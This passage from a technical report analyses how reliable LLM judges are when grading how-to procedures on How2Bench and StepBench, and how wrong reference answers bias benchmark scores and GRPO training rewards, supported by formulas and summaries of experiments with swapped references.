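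GPT-5 and How2Judge gave different labels to 19 of the 200 candidates. People agreed with GPT-5 on 12 of these and with How2Judge on 7, a difference small enough to be due to chance. How2Judge, the cheaper of the two, therefore seems to lose little accuracy.

Raw agreement can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports from tests of safety judges. If 95% of candidates were sound, a judge that passed everything would agree with people 95% of the time. Here the labels are split nearly evenly, which largely avoids that problem. Guessing would produce about 50% agreement, so GPT-5 got about two thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement, and How2Judge about 61%.

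The comparison between the judges and individual annotators slightly favours the annotators. Each annotator is compared with the other two, which is only possible when those two agree, so Rahmani and colleagues left out the cases where they didn't. The human figures therefore omit some of the hardest candidates, while the judges' figures cover all 200.

### Why agreement can't reveal a bad reference

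The annotators read the same references as the judges, so this study, like the test on legal questions, would have counted a shared mistake as agreement. An annotator who noticed a bad reference might have failed a candidate that followed it, but the disagreement would have looked like an error by the judge rather than a problem with the reference.

The choice of procedures also made reference errors harder to notice. Chang and colleagues reasonably left out procedures that require specialist knowledge, since ordinary annotators couldn't have graded them. But readers are most likely to accept a plausible mistake in these procedures, and GPT-4.1 was least likely to catch one in them when it filtered the references. The 83.0% and 80.5% figures therefore apply to everyday tasks and may not hold for wiring, law or laboratory work.

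Rahmani and colleagues came close to measuring the effect of bad references. They tested the judges on the same 200 procedures that people had used to check GPT-4.1's editing. The editing failed that check for 37 procedures, so their references may be missing a necessary step, include an unnecessary one or have steps in the wrong order.

All 37 were still used as references, and the prompt described them as reliable. The researchers had the data to compare agreement on these 37 procedures with that on the other 163, but they report only the total. High agreement on the 37 would have suggested that people and judges were following the same mistakes. The researchers do acknowledge that StepEval's verdicts depend on the quality of the references.

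### Similar answers, opposite grades

A judge can also apply a reference inconsistently. The clearest published example is the procedure for copying and repairing a plasmid, which includes a detailed heating programme.

In Claude Opus 4.5's candidate, the machine is run "with appropriate cycling conditions". In Gemini 2.5 Pro's, it is run on a programme "optimized for whole plasmid amplification and nick repair". Neither gives a temperature, a time or a number of cycles, and their other three steps are close to the reference. The judge passed Claude's candidate but failed Gemini's for vagueness.

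Under a rule in the prompt's photography example, using a phrase such as "appropriate value" in place of a specific setting is a critical failure, so Claude's candidate should have failed too. The judge graded both candidates against the same reference, so the difference is a judge error. Chang and colleagues discuss Gemini's failure as an example of missing detail but don't comment on Claude's pass.

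GPT-5 refused to give laboratory instructions and offered only a general description, which the judge marked as a failure. This fits the definition, since nobody could carry out the procedure from the description, but it means a low score can reflect a refusal as well as a lack of knowledge.

The test's instructions may have encouraged the vague answers. They called for four steps, each a concise sentence with one main action, while the reference puts a whole programme into one step. A model that follows the instructions has little room for the details the judge checks for.

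### Longer answers score higher

In early experiments, Chang and colleagues found that rewording a procedure at greater length could raise its score even when they tried to add no information. They therefore fix the number of steps, ask for short sentences and show every model the same three examples. These controls brought candidates much closer in length to the references, which average about 97 tokens (words or pieces of words).

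Across candidates from seven models, some of the effect of length remained after accounting for topic, number of steps and number of resources. Each additional 1% of the reference's length multiplied a candidate's odds of passing by about 1.015, so an additional 10% raises the odds by about 16%. That would raise a 50% chance of passing to nearly 54%.

Some of this may not be bias, since a longer candidate may pass because it includes a temperature or a waiting time that a shorter one leaves out. The analysis can't separate useful detail from padding, but the rewording experiment suggests that padding alone can help.

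### What the model scores mean

How2Judge produced these How2Bench scores, which Chang and colleagues published in early 2026:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.1% |
| Qwen3 32B Instruct | 46.0% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 43.2% |
| Qwen3 8B Instruct | 35.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 30.2% |

The models rank in a plausible order, with larger models ahead of smaller ones from the same family. Scores also rose during training. A 1-billion-parameter version of Olmo 2 scored 0.06% near the start and 6.4% by the end of its general training, before instruction tuning.

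Since How2Judge learned from GPT-5, it might favour GPT-5's writing. To test this, Chang and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 regrade the same candidates from models in all three families. The ranking didn't change. A judge could still favour its own family slightly without changing the order, but the result makes a large bias unlikely. The comparison doesn't test the references, because every judge used the same ones.

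The scores depend heavily on the judge. Qwen3 8B, when allowed to reason before answering, scored 38.5% when graded by How2Judge, 32.6% by GPT-5 and 20.1% by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two smaller models also lost about half their score when Gemini replaced How2Judge, though the ranking of the three stayed the same. How2Bench is therefore better suited to comparing models than to estimating how often their instructions would work.

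Another experiment suggests that the judge doesn't simply reward resemblance to the reference. The researchers gave two Olmo models extra training in which certain web pages appeared up to ten times, then tested them on procedures from those pages. The smaller model nearly memorized the pages, with its perplexity on them falling from 10.4 to 1.4, but its score rose only from 14.0% to 16.5%. The larger model's score rose from 33.3% to 37.9%. If the judge mostly rewarded matching text, the gains should have been larger. This is only modest evidence, because a model that has memorized a page may not recall it when asked for a few short steps towards a reworded goal.

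Newer models score higher on StepBench. In October 2026, Rahmani and colleagues reported that 92.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's procedures and 84.5% of Gemini 3 Flash's had no critical failure. StepBench seems to be an easier test than How2Bench, though. Its references have a median of four steps, and Qwen3 32B scored 73.8% on it, compared with 46.0% on How2Bench.

StepBench also shows how much a score can depend on the set of procedures. When the researchers switched to 214 wikiHow procedures published in 2026, scores fell by an average of 16.2 points, even after they adjusted for topic and length. The researchers don't claim to know whether the newer procedures are less familiar to the models, harder, or different in some other way.

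The same uncertainty affects comparisons within How2Bench. Each additional step in the reference multiplies the odds of passing by about 0.8, so a candidate with a 60% chance would have about 55% with one more step. Longer procedures leave more room for mistakes in both the model's answer and the reference. Scores also differ by topic. The reasoning version of Qwen3 8B scored 59.6% on education and jobs but only 26.9% on electronics and 25.8% on industrial tasks. The turnstile and waterproofing references came from these last two topics. Two examples can't show that bad references caused the low scores, but a low score could come from either bad instructions or a bad reference.

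## How a bad reference changes a score and a training signal: the mathematics

How far bad references shift a test score depends on how many there are and how often a model's candidates pass against them. In training, a wrong reference can weaken the reward for a goal, remove it or reverse it. Chang and colleagues calculate neither effect, so the score formulas and the eight-rollout examples are original to this report. They need only arithmetic. The theory of random errors comes from papers on training with unreliable graders, mostly for mathematics and code.

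### The effect on a score

Suppose that a share e of a test's references is bad. A model passes on a share q of the items with sound references and a share a of the items with bad ones. Its observed score is

S = (1 − e)q + e·a

If bad references are equally common on easy and hard goals, the model would have scored about q on a test with no bad references. The bias is then S − q = e(a − q). The pass rates a and q already include the judge's mistakes, so the formula measures only the bias from bad references.

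Suppose two models pass on 70% and 60% of the items with sound references. If a fraction e = 10% of the references are bad and both models pass on a fraction a = 20% of the items with bad references, they score 65% and 56% overall. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 9. As long as a is the same for both models, the gap is multiplied by 1 − e and the order can't change.

But a may well differ. A reference that repeats a popular mistake favours models that repeat it too.

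| | Pass rate on sound references | Pass rate on bad references | Score when 10% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 70% | 20% | 65.0% |
| Model Y | 68% | 50% | 66.2% |

Model Y is worse than Model X but scores higher. This happens whenever e(a_Y − a_X) is greater than (1 − e)(q_X − q_Y). With 10% bad references, a_Y must exceed a_X by more than nine times the difference between q_X and q_Y, which here means more than 18 points.

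This gives a rough test of the published How2Bench ranking, in which GPT-5 led Claude Opus 4.5 by 3.7 points. GPT-4.1 rejected 3.4% of the references in its own check. If that share were bad, the bad references couldn't explain the whole lead, because even a 100-point difference in *a* would add only 3.4 points. If 10% were bad, GPT-5's pass rate on them would have to be 37 points higher than Claude's to explain the lead, which seems unlikely for two strong models. Qwen3 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B were just under 3 points apart, so with 10% bad references, a difference of about 29 points would explain their gap.

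Comparisons between topics are less reliable, since e can vary from one topic to the next. Suppose a model is equally good at two topics, passing on 60% of sound references and 20% of bad ones in each. If 2% of the references are bad in the first topic and 15% in the second, the model scores 59.2% on the first and 54.0% on the second.

Bias of this kind differs from sampling error, the random variation that comes from testing on one set of goals and not another. For a score S on n items, the standard error is √(S(1 − S)/n). A score of 68% on 7,000 items has a standard error of about 0.56 points, and four times as many items would halve it. Suppose that 10% of the references are bad and that a model with q = 68% passes on 20% of them. Its score is 63.2%, which is 4.8 points too low. More items from the same pipeline would make that score look more precise without reducing the bias.

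If an audit estimates e but not a, we can still bound q. Since a lies between 0 and 1, q lies between (S − e)/(1 − e) and S/(1 − e). For example, if 10% of the references are bad, GPT-5's overall score of 68.0% means its score on the sound ones is between 64.4% and 75.6%.

Training can also raise a score by raising only *a*, the pass rate on bad references. A model trained on references from the same pipeline may learn their recurring mistakes. If 10% of references are bad and *a* rises from 20% to 50%, the score rises by 3 percentage points, even though the model's procedures have not improved.

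### Four routes from the reference to the reward

In How2Everything, GPT-4.1 rewords the goal to fit the reference. After that, the reference can affect a grade or reward by four routes:

- The judge compares the candidate with it.
- The resource list contains only things that its steps mention.
- The model must write exactly as many steps as it has.
- In training, its length sets a target for the length of the candidate.

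The training reward is the sum of three parts. The judge gives 1 or 0. A simple program gives another 1 if the steps are numbered consecutively and their number is right, and 0 otherwise. The last part is the length reward, which discourages padding:

R_len(r) = 1 if |r − 1| ≤ 0.2, and otherwise exp(−5 × (|r − 1| − 0.2)/0.8)

Here r is the candidate's length in tokens divided by the reference's. A candidate within 20% of the reference's length gets full credit, and the reward falls quickly outside that range.

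When a reference lacks an essential step, a candidate that includes the step can be penalized through all four routes. For example, an invented reference for replacing a light switch has five steps: remove the cover plate, disconnect the old switch, connect the new one, screw it into place and refit the plate. It omits the step of turning off the electricity.

A safe candidate must turn the power off at the start and on again at the end, for a total of seven actions. The circuit breaker isn't on the resource list. The judge might count turning off the power as an unnecessary extra action, since its prompt presents the reference as guaranteed to work. But the prompt also allows practical additions, so a sensible judge would probably pass the candidate.

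The step-counting program, however, applies a fixed rule and gives a seven-step candidate a score of 0. The model could drop two original steps to make room, but the judge might then find a critical action missing. The model could also merge some steps, but that would break the instruction to put one main action in each.

Length can add to the penalty. If the reference has 60 tokens and the two extra steps add 20, r is 1.33 and the length reward is about 0.43. The safe candidate then earns 1 + 0 + 0.43 = 1.43, while a candidate that leaves the power on earns 3. Training would push the model towards the dangerous candidate even though the judge passed both.

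### Eight rollouts and a wrong reference

Chang and colleagues trained their models with GRPO, using groups of eight rollouts. Suppose two of the eight are sound and the judge compares them accurately with the reference. If all eight also earn the same format and length rewards, only the judge's grades affect the advantages.

| Reference | Rollouts that pass | Advantage of the two sound rollouts | Advantage of the six unsound rollouts |
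|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | The two sound ones | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Inverts every grade | The six unsound ones | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| Recommends milk | One unsound one that uses milk | −0.38 | +2.65 for the one with milk, −0.38 for the rest |
| Omits the rinse | The two sound ones and three that also omit it | +0.77 | +0.77 for those three, −1.29 for the rest |
| Impossible | None | 0 | 0 |

Inverting every grade replaces each reward r with 1 − r. The mean also becomes 1 minus its old value, so each rollout's difference from the mean changes sign, while the spread stays the same. Each advantage therefore changes sign but keeps its magnitude, and training lowers the probability of sound procedures by as much as it should have raised it.

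Complete inversion is probably rare for procedures, because unsound candidates go wrong in different ways and one bad reference is unlikely to match them all. The milk reference is a more plausible case. It affects the sound rollouts less, but the one rollout that shares its mistake receives a larger advantage than any rollout does when the group is graded against a sound reference. The advantage is large because only one rollout passes, and it would be just as large if that rollout were correct.

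When the reference omits the rinse, training still reinforces the correct rollouts. But it reinforces the three that skip the rinse just as much, so this comparison gives the model no signal about rinsing.

A reference that no rollout can match produces no signal from the judge. According to *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026), a label, right or wrong, influences training only if the model can produce rollouts that match it. The references that a filter can most easily recognize as absurd may therefore do little harm through the judge, while a plausible mistake that the model is already inclined to make can do much more.

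When every rollout in a group fails, it is also hard to tell whether the reference is impossible or the goal is too difficult for the model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of unreliable graders, found that groups with identical rewards are common even when the grader is correct. Some training methods discard such groups.

That remedy works less well when format and length rewards are added, because the totals may still differ. Suppose the reference has 97 tokens and all eight rollouts fail. Seven are within the length limit, and one has 118 tokens, about two over the limit. Its length reward is 0.90, so its total is 1.90 and the others have 2. The advantage formula gives the long rollout −2.65 and each of the others +0.38, a difference of about 3.02. If the judge had passed two of the other seven, the difference between the long rollout and the other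 failures would have been only about 0.23.

The cause is the division by the group's spread, which magnifies small differences when there are no large ones. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for random noise in rewards. The minimum error in the training update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so halving their spread quadruples that error. The length reward is a fixed rule, not random noise, but the division magnifies it in the same way. With an impossible reference, training can therefore teach the model about length instead of procedures.

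### When errors average out

Some reward errors are less harmful than they look. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, analyse a grader that inverts all the grades in a group with probability p and otherwise grades correctly. If A is the correct set of advantages, the model receives A with probability 1 − p and −A with probability p. The expected advantage is

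(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

When p = 10%, the signal keeps 80% of its strength and still points in the right direction on average. It disappears at p = 50% and reverses above that.

The result depends on several conditions:

- No part of the reward escapes the flip. In the paper's coding experiments, an answer without a code block keeps its penalty of 0.25 whatever happens to the other grades, so the model can still learn about format when p is 50%.
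- The update is not clipped. Clipping removes the incentive to keep changing a token's probability once it has moved too far from its value when the rollout was sampled. It has no effect on the first update after sampling but can matter later.
- The grader draws the error afresh each time the model sees the prompt.

The formula also describes an average over possible errors for one fixed group of rollouts. The optimizer may rescale the update before applying it.

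A small extension that is not in the paper covers references that make the judge give every rollout the same grade. Suppose a share z of references does this and a share v inverts every grade. If bad references are equally common on all kinds of goals, the expected advantage is (1 − z − 2v)A. An inverting reference reduces the expected advantage twice as much as one that makes all grades equal, because it removes a correct signal and adds a wrong one. With z = 6% and v = 4%, the judge's signal would keep 86% of its strength.

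Flips can also be independent, so that each rollout's grade has its own chance of being wrong. Plesner and colleagues show that independent flips give the same expected rewards as whole-group flips but not necessarily the same expected advantages, because GRPO scales each group after the errors have occurred. In the group of eight with two sound rollouts, a sound rollout's expected advantage at p = 10% is about 1.35 with independent flips and 1.39 with whole-group flips. Although these averages are close, whole-group flips leave 90% of groups graded without error, while independent flips leave only 43%.

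Errors from a bad reference fit neither pattern well. All eight rollouts are graded against the same reference, so their grading errors are related, but the reference may make only some of the grades wrong. The same errors also recur whenever the reference is used. Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled experiments don't model such persistent errors.

Suppose a model makes ten passes through a training set in which 10% of the grades are inverted. If the errors are resampled on each pass, a typical goal receives about nine correct signals and one inverted one, so the correct signals outweigh the error. If the errors are persistent, the same 10% of goals receive inverted signals on all ten passes. The average error rate is the same, but these goals never receive a correct signal, so the model can learn the wrong procedures for them and may apply those procedures to similar goals.

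In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) object to experiments with random flips, arguing that graders in practice are often fixed rules, which repeat their mistakes.

In How2Everything, an error in a single reference may rarely affect more than one training step. Chang and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps with four goals in each batch. If each step used one new batch, the model saw about 4,000 of the 100,000 goals in the training set. The errors that recur during training would then be those that many references share, such as a popular misconception or the omission of warnings, which GPT-4.1's rewriting rules can cause.

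### False passes, false fails and the speed of learning

Graders usually make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, allow for this with separate error rates. Let ρ⁺ be the false-pass rate, the share of unsound candidates that pass, and ρ⁻ the false-fail rate, the share of sound candidates that fail. The grader's ability to tell them apart is

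J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that passes sound and unsound candidates equally often has a J of 0, and one that passes unsound candidates more often has a negative J.

Their model treats the answers to a prompt as a few recurring approaches, some good and some bad, and follows the probability u that the model chooses a bad one. In a very large group, the average advantage of good answers exceeds that of bad answers by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. With only one good and one bad approach, u changes at the rate

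du/dt = −η × (J/σ) × u²(1 − u)²

where η is the learning rate. Only J can change the sign. If J is positive, bad answers die out; if it is zero, there is no systematic change; and if it is negative, they take over. Learning also stalls when u is close to 0 or 1, because nearly all the answers are then of the same kind and there is little to compare.

How2Judge passed about 20.4% of the candidates that human graders failed and failed about 18.6% of those they passed, so its J was about 0.61. If a quarter of a model's rollouts are sound, a perfect judge would separate sound from unsound rollouts by 2.31 on average, while How2Judge would separate them by 1.27. These figures count only judge error. If 6% of references were also silent and 4% inverting, as in the earlier example, the average J would fall to about 0.52.

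That is still well above zero. Rad and colleagues conclude that errors then slow training but don't change where it ends up. They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps.

The equation describes one prompt at a time, so a goal whose reference inverts the grades has a negative J, however high the average J is across goals. Training on that goal alone would end with the model always choosing a bad procedure. In practice, training on other goals also affects what the model chooses for this one, but the equation leaves that influence out.

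The equation further assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rate for every bad approach, but a reference that recommends milk favours one bad approach over all others. It also assumes that the model starts with some chance of producing a good answer. The equation describes many small updates based on very large groups, so results from groups of eight will fluctuate around it.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) reaches a less optimistic conclusion from similar premises. It lets the error rates vary between prompts and finds the same weakening by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, but it also includes a KL penalty. The reward pulls the model away from its starting point and the penalty pulls it back, so when the reward is weaker, the two balance closer to the starting point. As long as J is positive, the model still ends up better than it started, but strictly worse than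 it would have been with clean rewards, however long training lasts.

We can estimate how much worse "strictly worse" is by applying their formula to a model that starts with 25% sound answers and a judge with How2Judge's error rates. With a very strong penalty (a coefficient of 1), the model ends at about 53% sound answers, compared with 81% for clean rewards. With a coefficient of 0.1, it ends above 99.9% in both cases. The two theories therefore conflict much less when the penalty is weak.

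Both assume that, for a given prompt, a grade's chance of being wrong depends only on whether the answer is good. Gupta and Joshi call such errors random, and call errors systematic if they depend on some other property of the answer. A model can learn to exploit systematic errors but not random ones. In their survey, random errors mostly slow learning, while false passes that a model can learn to trigger may halt its progress or make it collapse. A plausible mistake in a reference causes systematic errors, because a model can earn reward by copying it.

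### Correcting the reward

A developer who knows the error rates can adjust the rewards to compensate. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two corrections. The backward correction makes each reward right on average. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, who build on that work, write it as

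corrected reward = (observed reward − ρ⁺) / J

With How2Judge's error rates, the corrected reward is about 1.30 for a pass and about −0.33 for a fail. A sound candidate passes 81.4% of the time, so its corrected reward averages 1. An unsound candidate passes 20.4% of the time, so its corrected reward averages 0. The correction requires J to be positive, and dividing by a small J makes the rewards large and erratic.

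The forward correction reweights each rollout so that the average update points in the right direction. It needs only the false-fail rate, ρ⁻. One version gives passing rollouts a weight of ρ⁻ and failing rollouts a weight of ρ⁻ − 1, which are about 0.19 and −0.81 for How2Judge. The weight then averages zero for a sound rollout and −J for an unsound one, so on average training makes only the unsound ones less likely. The correction doesn't divide by J, which may help explain why Cai and colleagues found the forward version more stable under heavy noise.

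In GRPO, applying the backward correction to the rewards before calculating the advantages changes nothing if the judge's grade is the only reward and the error rates are the same for the whole group. The correction subtracts the same number from every reward and divides by another, and the advantage formula cancels both operations. Cai and colleagues report improvements in a GRPO system, so they presumably apply the correction at a different point. In How2Everything, correcting the judge's grade before that calculation would have some effect, because it would give the grade more weight relative to format and length.

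Estimating the error rates is harder for procedures than for tasks that a computer can run. Sumyk and Kosovan set aside a third of their tasks, labeled them with the true outcomes and measured the grader's errors against those labels. The human labels for How2Score can only partly serve this purpose, because they can be used to find errors by the judge but not errors in the reference.

Cai and colleagues estimate the false-fail rate during training by having a small language model recheck answers that a rule-based grader has rejected. The recheck can recover a correct fraction that the grader rejected because of its format. But if the small model receives the same bad reference, it is likely to confirm the wrong rejection. Without a reference, the model would have to supply the right procedure itself.

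Even accurate average rates can't fix an inverted group, because dividing by a positive J changes the size of the rewards but not their order. The unsound rollouts still get the highest rewards. Reversing the order would require a separate, negative J for that goal, but a developer who knew enough about the reference to set one could delete the reference instead.

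## Experiments that give judges a wrong reference

A bad reference can invert a grade or only weaken it, depending on how the judge handles the reference. The judge might accept the reference's mistake, or it might detect the mistake and grade by what it learned in training. Researchers can test this by replacing good references with bad ones and having judges grade the same candidates again. The most detailed experiment of this kind uses questions with short answers, which are much easier to replace with wrong versions than procedures are.

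### Thirteen judges and a swapped answer

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen judges on questions from four datasets. It used about 1,000 questions each from SciQ (science), PopQA (largely "who" questions) and NQ-Open (general knowledge), and 452 from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time.

They replaced the reference answers in two ways. In a random swap, the new answer came from another question in the same dataset and only had to be the same type of thing. Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* became Bing Russell, an American actor. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a mistake that a person might really make, such as Iceland being made up of glaciers instead of volcanoes. The researchers kept only swaps that conflicted with the judges' beliefs. (A judge's belief here means the answer it gives or accepts when it has no reference.)

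GPT-4o then wrote two candidates for each question, one with the original answer and one with the swapped answer. Each judge graded both candidates against both references, which makes four pairings. Lee and colleagues counted these verdicts as accurate:

| | Candidate: volcanoes | Candidate: glaciers |
|---|---|---|
| Original reference: volcanoes | Pass | Fail |
| Swapped reference: glaciers | Fail | Pass |

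In this experiment, "accuracy" therefore measures whether a judge follows the reference. A judge given the swapped reference is scored as correct when it fails the candidate answer that mentions volcanoes. Lee and colleagues defend this measure by arguing that a judge should grade by the reference it receives, because facts change and some tests use false facts on purpose.

With the original references, most judges scored above 90%. With swapped references, scores varied widely. On SciQ with random swaps, GPT-4o fell from 98.5% to 49.8% and Llama 3.3 70B from 96.0% to 36.2%, but GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Plausible swaps lowered scores less. For example, GPT-4o scored 77.1% on SciQ.

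Lee and colleagues conclude that all the judges show substantial drops, but that is too strong, since GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset. They are right that a larger model isn't necessarily more likely to follow the reference it is given, since Qwen2.5 32B lost more than Qwen2.5 7B in several comparisons. Training a model to reason before answering does seem to help. On SciQ with random swaps, the ordinary version of Qwen3 30B scored 49.3% and the reasoning version scored 85.2%.

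### Obedient grades and true grades

When the reference is wrong, a judge that follows it gives both candidates the wrong grade. Accuracy here measures how often a judge follows the reference, so subtracting it from 100% gives the share of grades that were true. On SciQ with random swaps, that share was 4.7% for GPT-5 and 50.2% for GPT-4o.

It would be natural to infer that GPT-4o corrected about half of the bad references, but the results for each pairing show something else. These are the pass rates on SciQ when a random swap had made the reference wrong:

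| Judge | Passed the true answer | Passed the false answer matching the reference | Accuracy as obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.2% | 98.8% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 14.0% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 8.8% | 18.3% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning version | 76.0% | 92.7% | 58.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 76.9% | 47.1% | 35.1% |

GPT-4o failed nearly every candidate. It usually failed both the true answer, which didn't match the reference, and the matching answer, which was obviously false. In effect, a candidate had to agree with both the reference and GPT-4o's own knowledge, and none could. The two small Qwen models had similar accuracies, but one failed most candidates and the other passed most. Among these five models, only Qwen2.5 72B clearly favoured true answers, and it still passed almost half of the false ones.

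The quantity J from the previous section measures how well a grader separates sound candidates from unsound ones. Because there are equal numbers of true and false candidates here, J is 1 minus twice the obedience accuracy. J is about 0 for GPT-4o, −0.91 for GPT-5 and +0.30 for Qwen2.5 72B. With the same bad references, a model would get almost no signal from GPT-4o as the judge and a strongly inverted one from GPT-5.

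With plausible swaps, J was negative for every judge on every dataset, because no accuracy was below 64%. On SciQ, GPT-4o passed 60.5% of the false answers and only 6.3% of the true ones. The results for plausible swaps are more relevant to mined references, because the mistakes that survive a filter such as GPT-4.1's are likely to be plausible. The filter will remove an implausible mistake like Bing Russell more often than a plausible one like the glaciers.

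Of the thirteen judges, GPT-5 followed its reference most often. Chang and colleagues trained How2Judge to reproduce GPT-5's verdicts, so How2Judge may have learned the same tendency. We can't be sure, because it started as a Qwen3 model, and the ordinary Qwen3 models often overrode their references.

### When the judge shares the mistake

Lee and colleagues also ran a version in which the swapped reference did not conflict with the judge's own answer. They found questions that a judge had answered differently from the dataset, then used the judge's answer as the swapped reference. For GPT-5, this produced 351 questions from NQ-Open. The gap in accuracy between original and swapped references nearly vanished.

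This rules out the explanation that judges failed earlier because they could not follow the instructions or were confused by an unfamiliar reference. Either problem should have made them struggle here too. They had trouble mainly when the reference contradicted something they believed.

This result is rather discouraging for the grading of procedures. A judge can correct a bad reference only if it can recognize the mistake. If it has learned the same mistake, it will apply the reference consistently. If GPT-5 also accepts the errors that GPT-4.1 let through in How2Everything, its grades will look normal.

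Not every swap in this version was an error. In one published example, the answer should be a word for the separation of church and state. The dataset's answer is "separationism", and GPT-4o answered "secularism", which many people would accept. The experiment shows how judges behave when they agree with a reference, whether or not the reference is right.

Two further comparisons support the explanation that judges override references that contradict their beliefs. Judges overrode a reference more often when the swapped answer was a very famous person than when it was an obscure one. They also overrode references more often on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly, presumably because they hold the stable facts more firmly. If procedures work the same way, a judge might object to a web page with instructions to boil eggs for an hour but accept one with last year's filing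 fee. Old web pages are a poor source for facts that change quickly, and judges are more likely to defer to the reference on those facts.

### Instructions that did not fix the problem

Lee and colleagues tried four ways of getting GPT-4o to follow the reference it was given. The table shows how many points of accuracy it lost when they swapped the reference, so smaller numbers mean it followed the reference more closely.

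| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Explicit order to use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Examples of grading with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Reasoning, with a vote over several attempts | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

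The explicit order helped everywhere but left large gaps. Examples did little. With reasoning, GPT-4o followed the reference more often when the swap was plausible and, on SciQ, much less often when it was random. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had changed a verdict that followed the reference into one that did not, and in all 50 the judge appealed to outside knowledge. In the *Jungle Book* case, GPT-4o reasoned that the reference was incorrect, that the candidate repeated the error and that the answer should be Shere Khan, and then failed the candidate.

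The How2Score prompt combines a similar order with reasoning before the verdict, a combination the experiment didn't test. Judging by the separate results for order and reasoning, a judge given this prompt will probably defer to plausible mistakes in the reference but might object to absurd ones.

Whether a remedy "failed" depends on what the developer wants. Lee and colleagues want judges to treat the reference as authoritative, and they suggest training judges on examples where the right verdict contradicts the judge's beliefs. That training would be useful for a test with carefully checked answers, but with references from the web, it would remove one of the few ways a grade can still be correct when the reference is wrong.

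### One wrong step in a turkey recipe

Suppose a mined reference for thawing and roasting a frozen turkey has ten steps. Nine are fine, but the second leaves the turkey on the kitchen counter overnight. Food safety agencies advise against this because bacteria can multiply on the outside while the middle is still frozen. One candidate thaws the turkey in the refrigerator for three days, and another leaves it on the counter. Both are otherwise sound.

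| How the judge treats the conflict | Refrigerator | Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the reference | Fail | Pass |
| Follows its own knowledge | Pass | Fail |
| Requires agreement with both | Fail | Fail |
| Accepts agreement with either | Pass | Pass |

A judge that follows the reference copies its error into both grades. In training, it would reward the model for writing procedures that leave poultry on the counter. The error is at least traceable, because anyone who reads the reference can see why the refrigerator procedure lost, and correcting that one step will correct the grades.

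The judge that relies on its own knowledge gets both grades right. But it has graded by an unwritten standard, and the same habit can produce wrong grades when the reference is correct. American guidance used to recommend cooking whole turkeys to 82°C and now recommends 74°C. A judge that relies on the old figure could overrule a correct reference and fail candidates that cook the turkey to 74°C. A judge that relies on the new figure would disagree with the first, and nothing in the test would show why.

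We can estimate when overriding is worth the risk. Let e be the share of references that are wrong, c the share of those that the judge correctly overrides, and w the share of sound references that it wrongly overrides. If each override changes one grade, overriding improves the grades overall when

e × c > (1 − e) × w

If 5% of references are wrong and the judge corrects half of those, the benefit disappears once it wrongly overrides more than about 2.6% of the sound ones, because sound references are so much more common. Overriding becomes more worthwhile as references get worse, so how closely a judge should follow them depends on an error rate that Chang and colleagues haven't measured.

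A developer could avoid the choice by having the judge grade by the reference and separately flag any steps in it that seem wrong. A person could then review the flagged references.

### Wrong references for longer answers

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the conditions of grading procedures. The researchers collected 1,200 answers by six models to questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance. Analysts with finance degrees labeled each answer, and a single mistake made an answer wrong, much as one critical failure does in How2Score. Five models then judged the answers with different kinds of reference.

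Unlike Lee and colleagues, Krumdick and colleagues measured how closely the judges agreed with the analysts on whether an answer was correct. They used Cohen's kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The average kappa was 0.69 with human-written references and 0.21 with deliberately wrong ones.

Nearly all of this damage came from false fails, as judges with a wrong reference rejected many correct answers but passed few incorrect ones. The models had written their answers without seeing the bad references, so they would rarely have made the same mistakes. Lee and colleagues got so many false passes partly because they had GPT-4o write candidates to match each error. In ordinary use, I expect a bad reference to cause mostly false fails unless its mistake is a common one.

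Krumdick and colleagues found that a slightly incorrect reference could be worse than an irrelevant one or none at all. This fits the difference between plausible and random swaps, since a judge seems more likely to rely on its own knowledge when a reference is obviously useless.

GPT-4o sometimes overrode a wrong reference here too, although its prompt included the line "the reference answer is always correct". One reference swapped the definitions of annuities (contracts that pay an income) and IRAs (American retirement accounts). GPT-4o pointed out the error and passed a correct answer. None of the other four judges did this. Most of the other passes under wrong references were mistakes, such as a judge claiming that the answer matched the reference when it didn't, so a judge that goes against a reference may just have misread it.

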